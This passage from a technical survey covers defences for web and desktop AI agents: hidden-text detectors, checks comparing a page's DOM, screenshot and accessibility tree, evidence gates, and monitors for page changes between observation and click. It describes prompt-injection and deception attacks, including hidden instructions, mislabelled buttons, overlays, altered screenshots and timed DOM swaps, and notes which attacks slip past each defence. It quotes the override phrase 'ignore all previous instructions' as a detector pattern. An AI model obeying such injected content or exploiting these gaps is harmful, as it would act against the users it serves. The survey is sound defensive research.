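The main advantage of this method is that it can find hidden text that every rule in the table above would miss. For example, a font file determines the shape the browser draws for each character, and a malicious one can draw characters as blanks while the text keeps an ordinary size, colour and position. Murray made 26 test documents, 10 of them web pages, covering nine kinds of hiding, including this one. The tool found the hidden text in all 26.

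OCR doesn't detect exactly the same text as a person, which causes errors in both directions. The software that Murray used can read near-white text on a white background, which a person would miss, so he blurs low-contrast areas before running it. The software also fails on some text that people can read, especially in very small type or unfamiliar alphabets, and the test then reports visible words as hidden.

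The test also checks only for DOM words that are missing from the pixels, so it does not detect an instruction inside a picture, where the words are in the pixels but not in the DOM. The Sentinel does not detect such an instruction either.

### Hidden and prompt-like

PhantomLint does not flag everything that fails the OCR test. It first searches each block for passages that resemble instructions to a language model, using a small model that compares their meaning with a list of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". If S is the set of suspicious passages, the tool reports

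S ∩ Δ,

which is the text that is both suspicious and hidden. It runs OCR only on blocks where S is not empty, which saves time.

Either condition alone would produce many false alarms. Many pages discuss prompt injection openly, and Murray's paper quotes several examples. In the Common Crawl part of the live-web study, Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches for their phrases but confirmed only 12,075 as injections. Typical mistaken matches were tutorials, code examples and news articles. Flagging all hidden text would be no better, because legitimate pages hide text for many reasons, as a later section describes, and each OCR error would add another false alarm.

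The Sentinel, by contrast, blocks a page if any text is hidden or if the small model classifies any text as malicious, so a false alarm from either test blocks the page.

Because PhantomLint requires both conditions, an attack escapes if it avoids either one. Hidden text that states a false price or praises a product doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint never checks whether it is visible. The tool detects hidden instructions, which are only some of the possible contradictions between a DOM and a screenshot. Murray designed it so that other prompt detectors can replace the phrase list, but any replacement would still limit the search to text that looks like a prompt.

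Murray collected 119 real documents that contained instructions to language models, 113 of them hidden and 6 visible. The tool flagged at least part of the instruction in all 113 and flagged none of the 6. However, he found most of these documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's own list. The results therefore show that the OCR test works on real files, but not that the tool would recognise instructions worded differently. Also, only 24 of the 113 documents with hidden instructions were web pages.

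To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on all 3,257 papers then listed as accepted for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, a false alarm rate of 0.09%, all because of OCR errors next to wording that resembled a prompt. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. Their authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

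The false alarm rate can't be assumed to hold for web pages. A research paper has almost no reason to contain hidden text, while an ordinary web page may hide menus, dialogs and labels for screen readers. Requiring prompt-like wording should exclude most of these, but the evaluation included only two web documents without hidden instructions, which is too few to confirm this.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for web agents. On a 2021 laptop, the tool averaged 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the smaller collection, which was mostly short CVs. A 44-second check at each step would add more than four minutes to a six-step task. Checking only the parts of a page that have changed could be much faster, but Murray built the tool to scan finished documents and did not test this approach.

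### The insurance paragraph

Both tools would probably miss the booking page's off-screen insurance paragraph. Its text has normal size and opacity, so it passes the Sentinel's style tests, and Gemini Nano then receives a sentence that could come from any travel advertisement. The position condition in Lan and Kaul's formula would catch the paragraph if the software implemented it.

PhantomLint's OCR test would also catch it, because the crop would be empty and every word would count as missing. But the tool probably wouldn't run the test, since a recommendation to buy insurance doesn't resemble any phrase on its list. If the paragraph began by telling the reader to ignore all previous instructions, the tool would flag it.

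Neither tool would detect the page's mislabelled "Cancel" button, because both collect text nodes from the DOM and the button's written label is an attribute.

### Filters inside agent software

A visibility filter, like other consistency checks, should run before the agent's software simplifies the page, and a test in the live-web study suggests why. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of their injections, in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured Playwright snapshot and 0.2% with the raw server response.

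Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to structure, because markup can indicate that a passage is hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like any other sentence. Errors also explain part of the difference, since the HTML and raw pages were often too long for the models and led to errors in 20% and 26% of runs, respectively. Errors can't explain the result for snapshots, which caused them in only 3.5% of runs. But a snapshot may leave out some hidden text, so the models may have ignored the injection or never received it.

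In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much filtering contributes in complete agents. They tested six configurations of open-source agent software with seven models each. The attacks on web pages consisted of 158 tasks with prompt injections and 187 with deceptive designs, such as fake pop-ups or forms that ask for unnecessary card details. Each attack had a harmless twin that required the same actions. If an agent resisted an attack but couldn't complete the twin, the researchers attributed its resistance to incompetence and excluded the task.

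They then used the agents' logs to find the stage at which each successful defence took effect: when the software read the page, when the model planned, or when the software carried out the action. For page reading, the measure is

defence share = D / N,

where N is the number of attack tasks that the agent was capable of completing and D is the number in which page reading stopped the attack.

The share was 79% for Agent-E and between 10% and 19% for the other five configurations. Agent-E uses a tool that extracts the text and controls relevant to the task, and Wu and colleagues attribute the high share to this filtering. The tool selects by relevance and does not test visibility, so it could remove a visible but irrelevant advertisement and keep a hidden field that appears to belong to the task.

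To test their explanation, the researchers turned off the filter and gave Agent-E every element of the page. On 100 sampled tasks with GPT-4o, the defence share fell from 56.94% to 50.70%. They conclude that filtering helps because irrelevant content makes it harder for the model to notice suspicious content.

A drop this small is weak evidence. The percentages match 41 of 72 tasks and 36 of 71, a difference of about five tasks. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval from a rise of about 10 points to a fall of about 23. Using the same tasks in both runs may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the result is still compatible with no effect.

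With the filter off, page reading still stopped the attack in half of the tasks, so most of Agent-E's advantage at this stage must come from something other than the filter. One possible source is the language model that interprets the extracted page. In one example, it warned that a feedback form had no legitimate reason to request a credit card number. That judgement depends on the form's content, so the model could make it just as well if the field were visible.

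The sample also contained few cases that a visibility filter is meant to catch. More than half of the web attacks in the full set are deceptive designs, which generally work by being visible. Only one of the six injection methods hides form text through styling. If the sample reflected the full set, about eight of the 100 tasks used that method. The experiment therefore can't show how much removing invisible text would help an agent.

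Other results from the same study suggest that the planning stage matters more. Of the six configurations, Skyvern 1.0 was hijacked least often by prompt injections, at 8% compared with 25% for Agent-E, although page reading stopped only 15% of web attacks. Most of its defences took effect during planning, where its instructions repeatedly remind the model of the user's goal. Removing that reminder lowered planning's share of the defences from 71% to 54%, a larger drop than Agent-E's, though also on a sample of 100 tasks.

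## How can an agent check the element it is about to use?

Before an agent clicks a button, it needs to know only whether that button is what it appears to be, not whether the whole page is consistent. A check on one element can ignore the page's closed menus and screen-reader text. It can use slow methods such as reading pixels, because it reads a small crop instead of a full page. It can also compare properties that the filters for hidden text skip, such as the written label of the booking page's "Cancel" button. Its main limitation is that it happens after the model has read the page, when an injected instruction may already have determined which button the agent will choose.

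### Checks built for people

Browser developers faced a similar problem before web agents existed. In clickjacking, a page tricks a person into clicking something other than what they intended, such as a transparent button placed over a visible one. The site that receives the click can't distinguish it from an intentional one.

ClearClick, a feature of the NoScript extension for Firefox, compared how an element should look with how the browser displayed it. If a user clicked on embedded content that was transparent or partly covered, the extension stopped the click. It then showed the user the undisguised element and let them decide whether to continue, according to NoScript's description, quoted in Intego's *Firefox extension NoScript protects against Clickjacking*.

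Even this simple comparison needed a tolerance. Maone and Naman discuss it in *ClearClick Algorithm explanation*, on NoScript's support forum. Maone, the extension's author, calls its opacity threshold of 0.3 arbitrary, but says users should still be able to see what is going on at that level. Harmless content could also set off a warning. A Mozilla bug report describes a warning about Firefox's own click-to-play panel, which covered a video until the user activated it.

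*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) proposes InContext, a defence that moves the check into the browser. A site marks its sensitive elements, and the browser accepts a click on one only if the person could see both the element and the pointer, and had time to react to any change. Maone points out that because sites opt into this check, it can be stricter than ClearClick and allow no transparency.

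The attacks that Huang and colleagues designed had success rates of 43% to 98%. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, the success rate of one attack, which misled people about their pointer, fell from 43% to 16% when the browser blocked custom pointers, and to 2% when it instead froze the screen and highlighted the target. A year later, *Clickjacking Revisited* (2013), a conference talk, presented five attacks that got past the defences of the time, some with a 100% success rate. They targeted human perception, which a browser can't check even when it verifies what it displays.

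Freezing and highlighting rely on human attention, so they would do little for an agent. Comparing an element with its appearance transfers to agents much better.

### Four rules for one element

Suppose the agent proposes to use element e, and its software will click at the point (x, y). Four rules cover the main contradictions:

1. The label rule compares the element's visible text with its accessible name, after reducing both to lower case and single spaces. It flags e if neither string contains the other.
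2. The pixel rule scrolls e into view and crops the screenshot to its box. It flags e if the box is empty or the crop doesn't show the element.
3. The top-element rule asks the browser which element would receive a click at (x, y). It flags e unless the answer is e itself or something inside it.
4. The destination rule reads the address that the link or form leads to. It flags e if that address doesn't fit the label, as when a link displays a bank's name but leads to a domain that the bank doesn't own.

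The label rule uses the same containment test that Zhang and colleagues used to find mismatched labels on live websites. It accepts a button that displays "Search" and is named "Search hotels". But it flags harmless synonyms, such as "Basket" and "Cart", and accepts a longer name that contains the visible word but means something else. The rule can't cover buttons with only an icon because they have no visible text to compare.

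The pixel and top-element rules can give different results for the same element. If a transparent element lies in front of a button, the button is still visible and passes the pixel rule, but it fails the top-element rule because the click would go to the element in front. If an opaque decoration that lets clicks through covers the button, the button fails the pixel rule but passes the top-element rule.

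The booking page's button fails the label rule because "Cancel" and "Confirm booking" have no words in common. It passes the next two rules, since it has an ordinary box with nothing in front of it. The destination rule might show which label is true if the form's address clearly belongs to a cancellation or a confirmation. But the site's owner also chooses that address, and there may be no address to read if a script handles the click.

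### Evidence before action

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built checks of this kind into what they call an evidence-carrying agent. In this design, the model may propose a click, but nothing it writes counts as evidence that the click is safe. Their reasoning is that a model can misread a page without any attacker, and that acting on the misreading is just as dangerous as obeying an injected instruction. The agent works as follows:

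1. The model proposes an action, such as a click at (x, y) on the element with label ℓ.
2. A fixed schema lists the conditions for that type of action. A click has three: an element with label ℓ exists at (x, y), ℓ matches the task, and ℓ comes from a safe source.
3. Three small programs, called verifiers, look for evidence in the DOM, in the text that OCR extracts from the screenshot, and in the accessibility tree. Each finding becomes a certificate, which records what the verifier found, where, how confidently, and how far its source can be trusted.
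4. A deterministic program, the gate, compares the conditions with the certificates. It allows the action if certificates support every condition. It asks the user if evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible. It blocks the action if evidence contradicts it or if the required proof of origin is missing.

The gate accepts a condition about trust only if at least one verifier reports a trusted source and none reports an untrusted one. A single report of an untrusted source therefore stops the action.

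The researchers also give an upper limit on the probability that a false claim gets an action approved:

P(approval) ≤ δ(schema) + δ(implementation) + Σ ε(p).

Here δ(schema) is the probability that the schema omits a necessary condition, δ(implementation) is the probability that an action bypasses the gate, and ε(p) is the probability that the verifiers support condition p although it is unfounded. δ(schema) can be large for new tools. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools without help, it found only 46% of the 50 conditions experts had listed, as measured by strict matching.

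Comparing views is meant to keep the error rate ε(p) small. If a false condition appears true in each of two views one time in ten, and the errors are independent, it appears true in both one time in a hundred. If the same manipulation causes the errors in both views, the rate stays at one in ten. With three views, the rates can be multiplied only if the three errors are jointly independent, which is a stronger condition than the pairwise independence the paper assumes.

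The tests give some direct evidence that a second view helps. In 100 attempts at each of four kinds of attack on the accessibility tree, the tree's verifier accepted the false claim every time, even after the researchers hardened the system. The gate, which also had evidence from the other views, approved none of the 400 actions. In a separate test of complete tasks, 70 attacks involved a false belief but no injected instruction. Of these, 40% succeeded when the gate used only one view, and none succeeded when it used all three. The full system also stopped the 70 attacks with injected instructions and completed all 60 harmless tasks.

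Four of the attack categories (mismatched labels, hidden elements, overlays and forged domains) correspond closely to the four element rules. None of the 100 attempts in each category got past the gate, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence. Their DOM verifier uses a library that parses HTML without laying out the page, so it could not have determined by itself which element was on top.

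The gate initially approved 15% of 1,500 other attack attempts. After the researchers fixed four weaknesses, such as confusion between characters that look alike, it approved none of 1,700. But all 100 attempts succeeded when they targeted two unhardened views together. A later section covers such coordinated attacks and attacks on DOM checks through advertisements.

The system checks destinations against a list of trusted domains kept outside the page. In six tests, the user's own request named a plausible but untrusted site. The gate blocked all six, while GPT-5.4, acting as a safety judge, approved four because the user had asked for them. In a test with a real browser, the gate allowed none of 85 unsafe actions, but it allowed only 30 of 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because they would have loaded pages from unverified domains.

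### The certificate check and the consistency gate

A much simpler version needs only the screenshot and the list of elements. Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes two of the three researchers behind the evidence-carrying agent, call it a certificate check and compare it with a design of their own, the consistency gate. Both begin in the same way:

1. The model reads the screenshot and the list, and proposes an element to click.
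2. The software crops the screenshot to that element's box.
3. It asks whether the crop shows the goal, for example a button that reads "Reservations".
4. If it does, the software clicks.

When the crop doesn't show the goal, the certificate check refuses the action. The consistency gate instead re-grounds, meaning that it scans the elements on the screen for one whose pixels show the goal. It then clicks that element.

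The crop matters because it leaves out the false label, which is in the list. The second question is about only this small piece of the screen.

### Four remedies compared

The researchers compared both designs with an undefended baseline and a pixel-priority prompt, which tells the model to go by the screenshot. All four were tested on the same MiniWoB++ clicks, using the four open models from the earlier tests and two kinds of conflict. In one, two elements' texts were swapped, as in the earlier tests. In the other, the list contained a stale node, an entry for an element that is not on the screen. The table gives the range across the four models.

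| | Baseline | Pixel-priority prompt | Certificate check | Consistency gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack rate, swapped text | 93–98% | 92–97% | 22–38% | 28–43% |
| Task error, swapped text | 96–100% | 95–100% | 96–100% | 56–75% |
| Refusals, swapped text | 0% | 0% | 59–77% | 0% |
| Hijack rate, stale node | 69–95% | 63–95% | 0% | 3–7% |
| Task error, stale node | 76–99% | 73–99% | 79–99% | 46–66% |
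| Extra queries per action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt barely helped, although a similar instruction had nearly closed gpt-5.4's Perception-Fusion Gap when that model only answered questions. The researchers attribute the difference to the form of the action, because the model still had to choose an entry from the falsified list. Following the instruction would mean finding the button in the screenshot, estimating its position, and choosing the entry with matching coordinates regardless of its text. This explanation is plausible, but the successful test used gpt-5.4 and the failed one used small open models, so a more capable model might benefit more from the prompt when it clicks.

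The certificate check prevented most hijacks but did not help agents complete more tasks, because a refused click counts as a failed task. This is clearest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With swapped text and the certificate check, 22% of its actions were hijacks and 77% were refusals, so almost none of its clicks were correct. With the consistency gate, 44% of its clicks were correct.

Of the remedies, only the gate substantially lowered both hijacks and task error, as the researchers emphasise. But it never refused an action in the swapped-text trials, so its remaining errors were presumably all wrong clicks. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that makes its wrong-click rate 56% (28% on the false element and 28% elsewhere), compared with about 23% for the certificate check. The gate also completed far more tasks than the certificate check.

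Results were weaker on AndroidWorld, where screens contain more elements. With swapped text, the gate still had a hijack rate of 55% to 77%, compared with 66% to 95% for the baseline and 14% to 36% for the certificate check. It also needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action, and each query gives the page more time to change before the click (see the next section).

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the certificate check let through hijacks in 14% of trials on these screens, while the gate ended in a hijack in 77%. Both designs use the same first check, so in most of its hijacks the gate must have rejected the false element and then clicked it anyway. It may return to its first choice when the search finds nothing better. A version that excludes the rejected element and refuses if no other fits might avoid this, but the comparison did not include one.

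### What if the position is wrong?

The certificate check and the gate both rely on the list giving the correct coordinates for each element's box. If the list gave the "Cancel" button the coordinates of another button, the crop would show that other button. The check could then reject the right element or approve the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues state that the gate is not designed to handle false coordinates.

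ClearClick depended on positions in the same way. The Tor Project's bug report *NoScript Clickjacking warning when clicking on embedded content* traces a false warning in Tor Browser to a patch that made the browser report the window's position as zero. As a result, ClearClick captured the wrong part of the window and warned the user because the capture didn't match the embedded content.

Ordinary scaling can cause similar errors. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), a tool layer for desktop agents, converts all positions to one coordinate system because agents otherwise confuse screenshot pixels, scaled pixels and screen coordinates. It then merges an accessibility element with a line of OCR text if both point to the same target. Adding TACTILE raised the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 41% to 50% on desktop tasks without attacks. TACTILE also changes how the agent acts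 and verifies results, so matching the views may account for only part of the gain.

### A guard that looks at the click point

Re-grounding on pixels also assumes that the screenshot is accurate. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack in which the agent's own software has been compromised and gives the model an altered screenshot. In the paper's demonstration, the altered image showed a harmless "Acknowledge Alert" button where the real screen had a button for resetting administrator credentials, and a click there opened the reset dialog. No language model took part, so the demonstration shows where such a click would land but not how often an agent would make it.

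One defence is a guard that runs outside the agent and intercepts every click. It crops a 100-by-100-pixel area around the click point and compares the crop with reference pictures of restricted and permitted buttons. It also compares the agent's stated reasoning with reference descriptions of dangerous and safe actions. If the closest match in either comparison is a restricted button or a dangerous action, the guard blocks the click. The whole check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The guard can only work against an altered screenshot if it captures the real screen itself.

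In a test on 260 screenshots of professional desktop programs, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct and three wrong clicks on each. The picture comparison alone caught 83% of the wrong clicks. When the reasoning comparison could also block clicks, the guard caught 87%. Both versions blocked 11% of the correct clicks. The wrong clicks seem to have landed at random points, which may be easier to recognise than a click on a neighbouring button.

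The picture comparison fails when a dangerous button looks ordinary. In 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", it caught none of the 10 dangerous clicks, while the reasoning comparison caught all 10. But the harm was explicit in the reasoning in those scenarios, for example that the agent was sending stolen keys. An agent misled by a false label would give an innocent reason for its click.

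This guard mostly recognises buttons that look dangerous and does little to detect mismatches between the button the agent means to press and the one it would click. It blocked all seven harmful actions in 13 desktop scenarios, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one was a real mismatch. In that case, the agent meant to press "Cancel" but would have clicked "Install Now". The guard blocked the other six because their buttons resembled restricted ones. For the same reason, it wrongly blocked two of the six safe actions, sending an email and emptying the trash at the user's request.

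The guard would probably allow a click on the booking page's button. A plain button showing "Cancel" and the reason "cancel the booking" both resemble the permitted examples, and the guard never reads the accessible name.

### Refuse or re-ground?

The better response to a failed check depends on how much worse a wrong click is than a refusal. Let a refusal cost 1 unit, a wrong click k units and a correct click nothing. With swapped text on MiniWoB++, the average costs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are

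certificate check: 0.23k + 0.77

consistency gate: 0.56k

The gate is better than refusal only if k is below about 2.3. For the other three models, the limit is between 1.7 and 2.1. Opening the wrong menu may fall below these limits, since the agent can close it again. An unwanted hotel booking is much more than twice as bad as having to answer a question, so refusal is better there.

This calculation covers only pages with a conflict, and most pages an agent visits will have none. When the views agreed, the gate's task error stayed within 4 percentage points of the baseline on MiniWoB++, but false refusals raised the certificate check's error to between 6% and 10% on MiniWoB++ and to as much as 48% on AndroidWorld. A strict check on every click would therefore interrupt users often. InContext avoided this by checking only the elements that a site had marked as sensitive. Agent software would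 have to identify those elements itself, and might rely on the false label to do so.

On the booking page, the certificate check and the gate can still allow the wrong click, because neither compares a button's pixels with its accessible name. Suppose the user wants to complete the booking, and the agent picks the button from the accessibility tree because its name there is "Confirm booking". The crop reads "Cancel", so the certificate check refuses the click, and the gate looks for another button that displays the right words. If the user instead wants to cancel, an agent that works from the screenshot picks the same button, and the crop matches what the agent is looking for. The certificate check and the gate would both allow the click, which books the room if the accessible name is the true label.

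The label rule would flag the button in both cases, but the agent couldn't use it to decide which label to trust. If the agent searched again by pixels, it would be assuming that the screen is right. It would be safer to show the user both labels and ask.

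## How are changes between looking and clicking caught?

The checks in the last section cover the page at one moment, but the agent clicks later, and the page's scripts, timers and network requests keep running in the meantime. Suppose the agent's software has compared the booking button's label, pixels and destination and found no conflict. If a script replaces the button half a second afterwards, the software hasn't checked the new one.

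Most of the delay comes from the model. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The action came an average of 6.51 seconds after the screenshot, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

### Time of check, time of use

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw arises when a program checks that a condition holds and later acts as though it still does. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents* that the classic cases involve files. A program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. An attacker who points the name at a different file between the two steps can make the program open a file it never checked.

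Operating systems offer two remedies. The program can keep a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or it can check and open the file in one indivisible step. A web agent can do something like the first by using element references. It generally can't do the second, because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the agent decides what to do.

Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s(c) is the state at the check and s(u) the state at the use, the agent is vulnerable when

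s(c) ≠ s(u) and Bind(a, s(c)) ≠ Bind(a, s(u)).

For a click at a fixed point, Bind is whatever element is at that point. If "Cancel" is there when the model reads the page and "Confirm booking" is there when the click arrives, both conditions hold. If only an advertisement elsewhere has changed, just the first condition holds, and the click is still safe.

Most of the defences below compare the page with its own earlier state. They can't catch a page that was false from the start, so they can only supplement the comparison between views.

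### Which agents go wrong

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites. All ten were vulnerable, but to different changes.

In five cases, elements moved or something appeared in front of them. The seven agents that click by coordinate failed in all five, while the three that act on element references failed in none. When the layout shifts, a reference still points to the same element, but a coordinate may not. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, clicking by coordinate gave some protection against false text.

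In seven other cases a value changed, and in the last two a time limit expired. All ten agents failed in all nine cases. On one page, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, but the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. The purchase button was the right element throughout, so a more reliable click would not have helped.

In some of the live cases, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed since it read the page. This is a harsh standard, because a person reading the price aloud could easily make the same mistake.

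### Comparing pixels before the click

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each click and runs three tests:

1. It compares the 160-by-160-pixel area around the click point in the old and new screenshots. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, must be at least 0.92.
2. It compares the rest of the screen. No more than 0.2% of the pixels may have changed noticeably in brightness.
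3. It compares the lists of open windows and looks for new ones with words such as "alert" or "warning" in their titles.

If any test fails, the software cancels the click. Together, the tests take less than 0.1 seconds, while Xu estimates that asking a language model to look again would take about 5 seconds.

The attacker in this study can run ordinary programs in the user's desktop session and makes each change one second after the agent's screenshot. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

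| Change during the gap | Wrong clicks without the defence | Clicks cancelled by the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A new window or notification appears | 30 of 135 | 135 of 135 |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| The DOM changes but the pixels do not | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

All 30 wrong clicks in the first row happened when the new window filled the screen. The defence also cancelled clicks in the other 90 trials, where the new window was smaller and Claude did not click on it even without the defence.

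The hidden window redirected 58% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. Xu had placed it where Claude usually clicks, and the other two models clicked slightly lower. The defence still detected the window in every trial with these models.

However, the margin was sometimes small. In the hidden-window trials, similarity averaged 0.54 but reached 0.89 in some, just below the limit of 0.92. A window that looked slightly more like the original button could have passed the first test.

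### A change that leaves no trace in the pixels

In the trials with a changed DOM, the agent clicked what looked like the "Place Order" button, but the form went to a different address. The two screenshots were identical, so comparing them could not have revealed the change. Xu attributes the single cancelled click to flicker from a browser animation, which could have occurred without an attack.

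This is the clearest case for a second view, because the DOM contained the information that the screenshots lacked. The top-element rule from the last section would also have detected this change if the software had run it just before the click, because a different element was in position to receive it. Xu proposes adding a DOM fingerprint, a short summary of the document that software can compare over time, but does not build one.

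The DOM isn't enough by itself either. It doesn't include operating system notifications or other programs' windows, so a monitor that read only the DOM would miss the changes in the first two rows of the table.

### What 30 harmless trials can show

Xu also ran the defence in 30 trials without an attacker, and it cancelled no clicks. This doesn't establish that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

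p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 30 trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/30, or about 10%. At that rate, 47% of tasks with six clicks would have at least one needless interruption (1 − 0.9⁶).

In the trials with a changed DOM, the attack left the pixels alone, so any cancelled click was in effect a false alarm. Each of the three models had one in 45 trials, or about 2%. Xu doesn't count these in claiming zero false positives.

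Those trials all used one simple checkout page. On a full-HD screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or about a 64-by-64 square. A single changing advertisement could exceed this limit, so the rate on ordinary websites may be much higher.

### Watching the DOM while the model plans

Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page continuously instead of comparing two snapshots. When the agent observes the page, the software starts two monitors that browsers already provide:

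- MutationObserver reports elements that scripts add or remove, changes to text, and changes to selected attributes, such as link addresses, disabled states and accessibility labels.
- ResizeObserver reports when the box of a visible element changes size, which can happen without any change to the DOM.

ResizeObserver doesn't report when an element moves without changing size. If new content pushed the element aside, MutationObserver would normally report that content. The monitors also can't detect changes inside frames from other sites, and these frames often contain advertisements.

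Just before the click, the software checks whether either monitor has reported anything. If neither has, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user.

The researchers added this defence to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. They counted a case as a failure if any of its ten runs went wrong. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence, even when prompted to be careful about page updates, and in none with it. The monitoring added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

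The test shows that the defence stops unsafe actions, but not that the agent remains useful. A defence that cancelled every click would also have had no failures, and the researchers do not report how many tasks the agent completed. When a one-time password expires, for example, cancelling the submission does not log the user in.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the final check and the click. To estimate the risk, Jiang and colleagues assume that planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely. If the attacker makes one change at a chosen time and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, the probability that the change falls within it is at most

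w / (b − a).

The estimated planning time is 10 to 15 seconds, so the predicted limit on the attack's success rate is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random time. These rates are about a tenth of the limit, perhaps because real planning times varied more than assumed.

Both the formula and the trials assume that the page can't detect when the agent is about to act. This may be optimistic, since Kang and colleagues logged agents' mouse movements from an ordinary web page.

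### Pages that keep changing

The defence tests whether the page has changed, which is the first half of the vulnerability condition, but not whether the change affects the planned action. It ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but cancels the click if any other change is reported.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshed advertisements, can cause false alarms, but they did not measure how often this happens. They suggest that websites keep their controls stable and separate from advertising. On a page where a share price updates every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to plan might never be allowed to click.

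A coarser comparison causes fewer interruptions but misses more changes. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that compares DOM fingerprints before and after each action to check whether the action had any effect. The fingerprint includes the page's address and title, node count, text length, scroll position and keyboard focus. Clocks and rotating banners do not disturb this comparison the way they would disturb a comparison of pixels.

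But this fingerprint would stay the same if "Delete" replaced "Cancel", because both words have six letters. The developers ran into this problem with tooltips of equal length. For some actions, they now also compare a hash, a short code computed from the full text.

In *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026), the agent may reuse its analysis of an earlier screenshot for routine clicks if the page address is the same and few elements have appeared or disappeared. Before a critical action, such as submitting an unfamiliar form, it waits for a new visual analysis.

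### Rechecking only the target

Another way to reduce false alarms is to test whether the target itself has changed. Chromium's code for browser agents (2025) does this by comparing the live page with the agent's last observation. Chromium's *tool controller* (2025) runs the check immediately before the action and, if it finds a mismatch, ends the request without acting. Another part of the code carries over the target's visible box from the last observation, presumably for this comparison.

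When an agent clicks by coordinate, Debian's copy of Chromium's *page_tool.cc* compares the frame at the click point with the one in the last observation. According to a comment in the file, this check is impossible if there is no earlier observation.

Because this check runs inside the browser, it can run much closer in time to the click than a check in outside software. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser command that performs an action only if a stated condition still holds, which would make the check and the click one indivisible step. Chromium's code shows how its check works, but not how often it catches a harmful change or blocks a harmless click.

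The check also has to read the live page, as a small test in *Nexus* (2026) shows. Its software numbers each observation and rejects any action not based on the latest one. In the test, it blocked both actions that were based on older observations. But when the page changed and the software had not taken a new observation, it allowed both outdated actions.

Agents that switch between views have a further problem, because an action through one view can make what they learned from another out of date. A click through the accessibility tree might open a dialog that covers the coordinates the agent took from a screenshot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, handle this with two guards that run before every relevant action, even when the model has requested several at once:

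- The target guard finds the referenced element again in the live accessibility tree. If the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the guard rejects the action. It never substitutes another element with a similar name.
- The layout guard applies to clicks by coordinate. It compares the visible windows, their stacking order, the active window and the window at the click point with the arrangement in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and gives the model a new screenshot.

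In both cases, the model can revise its plan without interrupting the user. In one recorded session, the layout guard blocked a series of actions in a word processor. The model then chose new coordinates from the fresh screenshot and completed seven actions.

On ordinary desktop tasks, 88 of 10,783 calls to the accessibility and screenshot tools (0.8%) ended in errors about outdated information. The researchers do not say how many of these would have led to a wrong click. They did not test the system without the guards, so the guards' contribution to its higher task scores is unknown. They also did not test it against an attacker.

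The layout guard compares windows but not the page content inside them. If a website swapped two buttons without opening a new window, a click by coordinate would still pass the guard. The target guard is better suited to that change because it tracks the element instead of its position.

Neither guard is designed to detect changes elsewhere on the page. The hotel could raise its price while the agent was planning, for example, without changing or moving the booking button. Jiang and colleagues' monitors would stop the click, but they would also stop it after many harmless updates. Their proposed browser command could avoid these unnecessary stops if its condition covered both the button and the price, but the agent would have to be able to specify which information its decision depended on.

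## How often do honest pages contradict themselves?

An honest page can fail a consistency check because of a harmless update, or because developers made its views differ on purpose, often to help people who use screen readers and sometimes to keep out scrapers (programs that copy data from websites). The table lists common causes and the rules they would trigger.

| Cause | How the views differ | Rule it trips |
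|---|---|---|
| Text meant only for screen readers | in the DOM and accessibility tree but not on the screen | style and rendering rules for hidden text |
| Descriptive labels | the accessible name differs from the visible text | label rule |
| Closed menus | in the DOM but not on the screen | style and rendering rules for hidden text |
| Content that loads late | missing from the view that the software captured first | pixel rule, change monitors |
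| Live tickers and clocks | one view has an older value | text comparison, change monitors |
| Custom fonts | the DOM contains different characters from those on the screen | rendering rule |
| Anti-scraping measures | the DOM contains decoys, or split or encoded text | hidden-text rules, text comparison |

### Text hidden on purpose

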